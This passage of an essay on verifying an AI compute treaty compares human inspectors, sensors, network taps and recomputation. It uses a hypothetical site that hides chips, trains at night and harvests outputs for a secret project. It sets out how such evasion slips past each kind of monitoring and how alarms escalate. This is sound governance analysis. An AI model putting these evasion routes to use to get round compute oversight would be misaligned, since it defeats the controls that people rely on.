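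Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. The Verifier can question a human inspector who wrongly clears a site, but if an AI inspector makes the same mistake, the parties may not learn why, even if they can reproduce it by running the AI again on the same records. Since a finding of violation could end a treaty, a person should probably have to sign it.

### One site under three regimes

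Suppose that a site declares 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, all answering users' requests with approved models. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* compares permitting such a site to letting countries without nuclear weapons keep nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The owner, however, is cheating in three ways:

- It has 500 undeclared chips behind a locked door.
- At night it trains small models on 500 of the declared chips.
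- It has an approved model attempt millions of programming tasks, so that a hidden site can train another model on the best attempts.

Ten inspectors spending five minutes on each server could check them all in about ten and a half hours. They could also compare the building with its plans and ask what is behind the door. The IAEA checks nuclear plants in a similar way, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. But the inspectors would probably miss the night-time training if the company left it out of the logs. They also couldn't read much of the site's output. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second, the site produces 1.7 trillion tokens a day. Ten people could read 1.6 million tokens in eight hours, about a millionth of that.

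Now suppose the owner installs sealed taps, power sensors and a trusted cluster, and no inspector visits. The cluster can confirm that approved models wrote the recorded answers, and the sensors would probably detect the night-time training. None of this equipment would detect the 500 extra chips if they had their own power supply and an untapped cable. The programming tasks would pass recomputation because the approved model did attempt them. An AI inspector might notice that one customer was sending millions of tasks with automatic tests attached, but some honest customers do that too.

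In an inspection that used both people and machines, people would trace the cables and open the doors before the owner loaded any models, and machines would then check the traffic and power. If the AI inspector flagged an unusual customer, a person could ask who the customer was and whether they had paid. Baker and colleagues consider such financial checks useful but too easy to fool to rely on alone.

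| | People alone | Machines alone | People and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they establish at an honest site | The number of chips and how cables connect them | Approved models wrote the recorded answers | Both |
| 500 extra chips | Likely to find them | Likely to miss them | Likely to find them |
| Night-time training | Likely to miss it unless someone talks | Likely to find it | Likely to find it |
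| Programming tasks for a hidden site | Likely to miss them unless someone talks | Might find them | Somewhat more likely to find them |
| What they expose | The layout, the staff and some customers' conversations | Verdicts and sensor readings | The layout, verdicts and sensor readings, and more after an alarm |

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If people would miss a violation 70 per cent of the time and machines 20 per cent, and their failures are independent, both would miss it 14 per cent of the time. The failures aren't independent if the people who installed the taps overlooked a cable, because the machines would then miss any violation that used it.

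Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Each could in principle verify compliance without the others. But false alarms add up as well. If each layer had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest site in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26 per cent.

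### After an alarm

Suppose the power sensors detect a steady once-a-second rhythm from 400 chips. The company could be training a model, but the same readings could also come from a software fault that makes the servers repeat a failed job, or from a test of an unannounced video service that handles requests in regular batches.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, and then check the suspicious area more intensively. If that didn't settle the matter, the parties could let the tests release more detail or let people read the records.

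The table shows how 1,000 alarms would move through such a process, using invented numbers. The last three columns show how many cases remain unexplained after each step.

| Step | What more the Prover reveals | Faults | Secret projects | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Nothing | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Query | An explanation, perhaps with a repair log | 90 | 60 | 9 |
| Recomputation of many more records from that night | Another verdict | 9 | 20 | 8 |
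| An assessor reads the records | Everything in them to one person, and one bit to the Verifier | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Twelve cases would go on to a challenge inspection, in which a team enters the site and opens the racks. Violations would account for 58 per cent of these cases, up from 1 per cent of the original alarms. An assessor would have read the records in only 37 cases, so most honest companies would have kept their secrets. However, three violators would have avoided inspection through explanation or computation.

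The two groups disagree about the later steps. Baker and colleagues would begin with readers from the Prover's own staff and, if necessary, finally let the Verifier read the code, which gives up confidentiality. Harack and colleagues would keep the output at one bit and restrict the assessor afterwards, for example by barring them from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. Their approach seems better suited to the unannounced video service, because the Verifier never needs to learn what the service is. But if the assessor reported a violation and the Prover denied it, the finding would be less convincing because nobody else would have seen the evidence.

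A query also gives information to the Prover. If a company is asked about 400 chips but heard nothing on the night it trained on 200, it learns roughly how much it can hide. The Verifier could disguise this threshold by also sending queries at random. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest keeping some details of the checks secret while publishing others for outsiders to test.

A violation could continue while these steps are carried out. In an extreme case, the Verifier could demand that the chips stay off until the investigation ends. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, this would cost the site $480,000 a day, and an honest company would want compensation. Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a Prover can't build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. If the Prover refuses to cooperate, the treaty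 could treat the refusal as a breach of procedure, without requiring the Verifier to prove that the Prover was hiding anything.

Someone still has to order the challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. They want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove a real obstacle, but tying the trigger directly to the sensors would be unworkable. At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's test, 10,000 chips would set it off about 1,100 times an hour. A Verifier could also try to set off the sensors to get a look inside. It would be safer for an inspection to follow automatically only if a query and further recomputation had failed to explain the readings.

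### What each added assurance gives away

Each step after an alarm gives the Verifier more confidence but usually reveals some of the Prover's secrets. Daley, drawing on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare, argues that with AI this tradeoff is self-reinforcing. Limits on access leave doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and that access reveals more as AI analysis improves.

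At the 10,000-chip site, the sensors that reveal night-time training also show how busy the service is at each hour, which would help a competitor estimate its sales. The inspectors who look for hidden chips also see the backup generators, whose locations would be useful to a military planner.

Some checks reveal much less protected information than others. Rerunning 3,000 records instead of 300 can catch smaller violations, but the output is still a single verdict. Better seals reveal nothing about the workloads. The parties could therefore use these methods heavily before asking for more sensor data or more visitors.

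However, even a perfect one-bit verdict has strategic value. If a rival learns that none of these chips is training a new model, it knows it has time to catch up. Daley considers an agreement that requires only advance warning of large training runs, and points out that a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give it.

### How the IAEA combines its sources

The IAEA compares several streams of information rather than relying on any one examiner. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three: what a state reports, what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and everything else, including news, trade data and information from other states. About once a year the agency compares them to judge whether the state is complying.

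Comparing declarations, inspections and shipping records can expose a violation that no single source would reveal. Suppose a site's owner declares 10,000 chips and inspectors count 10,000, but shipping records show that the owner received 12,000. The declaration and the count are both accurate for that building, but the other 2,000 chips are somewhere else.

People and machines already share this work at the IAEA. A system collects news reports, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and AI ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a similar public database for AI without anyone's permission. A compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low feasibility rating because no organisation has the power to demand one. A treaty could create that power, and the list would then be much better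 evidence than the news.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also put continuous monitoring first. They propose a new organisation that would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud use. It would also send inspectors to investigate anomalies and make routine visits to the most important sites. Challenge inspections would be a third layer. In their data on past treaties, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. That may be partly because those institutions inspect sites such as nuclear plants, which run for decades and so suit permanent cameras.

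### A staged agreement in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a combined regime in a scenario called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build AI that is smarter than people in every way, and delay it until 2040. The project recommends this scenario but doesn't expect it to happen.

Its boldest proposal is to make all AI research public. This would remove much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because the training code that foreign experts read would already be public. Machines would still have to protect weights and users' conversations. However, it is a lot to ask the leading companies to give up their most valuable methods.

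*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains how the parties would first allow only inference on monitored chips, and later allow training that they could verify. This puts the easier checks first. Lui supports work on inference checks but warns against putting most technical and political effort into them. Checks on training are harder to build, but they would let some training continue, so a government that dislikes a complete halt might accept them more readily.

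In *Plan A*, a follow-up on what the project still needs to study, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain about them. In the scenario, the parties quickly become confident that they can prevent the theft of weights, and they start building more capable models again in January 2030. Larsen says this date could be later, but the plan depends to some extent on the parties eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible.

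Larsen also estimates that cutting research computation to a tenth would slow a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a factor of about six, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. A project that lost nine-tenths of its chips would therefore not be stopped.

Another objection, which Larsen credits to Tom Davidson, is that Plan A leaves a large stock of chips that companies could quickly switch to research if the agreement collapsed. At the 10,000-chip site, the owner would only have to expel the inspectors and reconnect the fast cables. Larsen suggests studying a version that limits the chips themselves, which would also be easier to enforce.

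### Starting with people

People could start counting chips and installing cameras before the machines are ready. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes would also need little preparation. AI Frontiers goes further and argues that inspectors inside the companies could enforce a slowdown now. Starting early would also give the two sides practice in working together, and people will have to supervise installing the machines anyway.

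If the chips stayed off at first, as David (in Somerville) expects, people could check that they were off while revealing almost nothing secret. Machines would take over more of the work as the chips came back into use.

The parties risk signing an agreement that depends on unfinished machines, which can come too late, as the warhead detectors did. They would then have to keep the chips off, at great expense, or let people read more and more of the records, and they couldn't undo that disclosure once the machines arrived.

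People may also become less effective at exposing violations as AI does more of the research, because fewer of them will be in a position to report one. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might have reported a violation. If each accomplice has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 200 accomplices but only 18 per cent with 20. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical of agreements that rely on overseeing staff, because such oversight doesn't scale the way hardware checks do. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that AI systems doing engineering work be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but a company could remove that training, and only the few people who removed it would know.

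The tools are improving. In 2025 Harack and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale, but Anthropic's prototype can already handle a sample of short replies. The taps in Cankaya's design only record evidence, so the parties could install them before agreeing on an examiner, starting with the outside links and adding the internal ones in phases.
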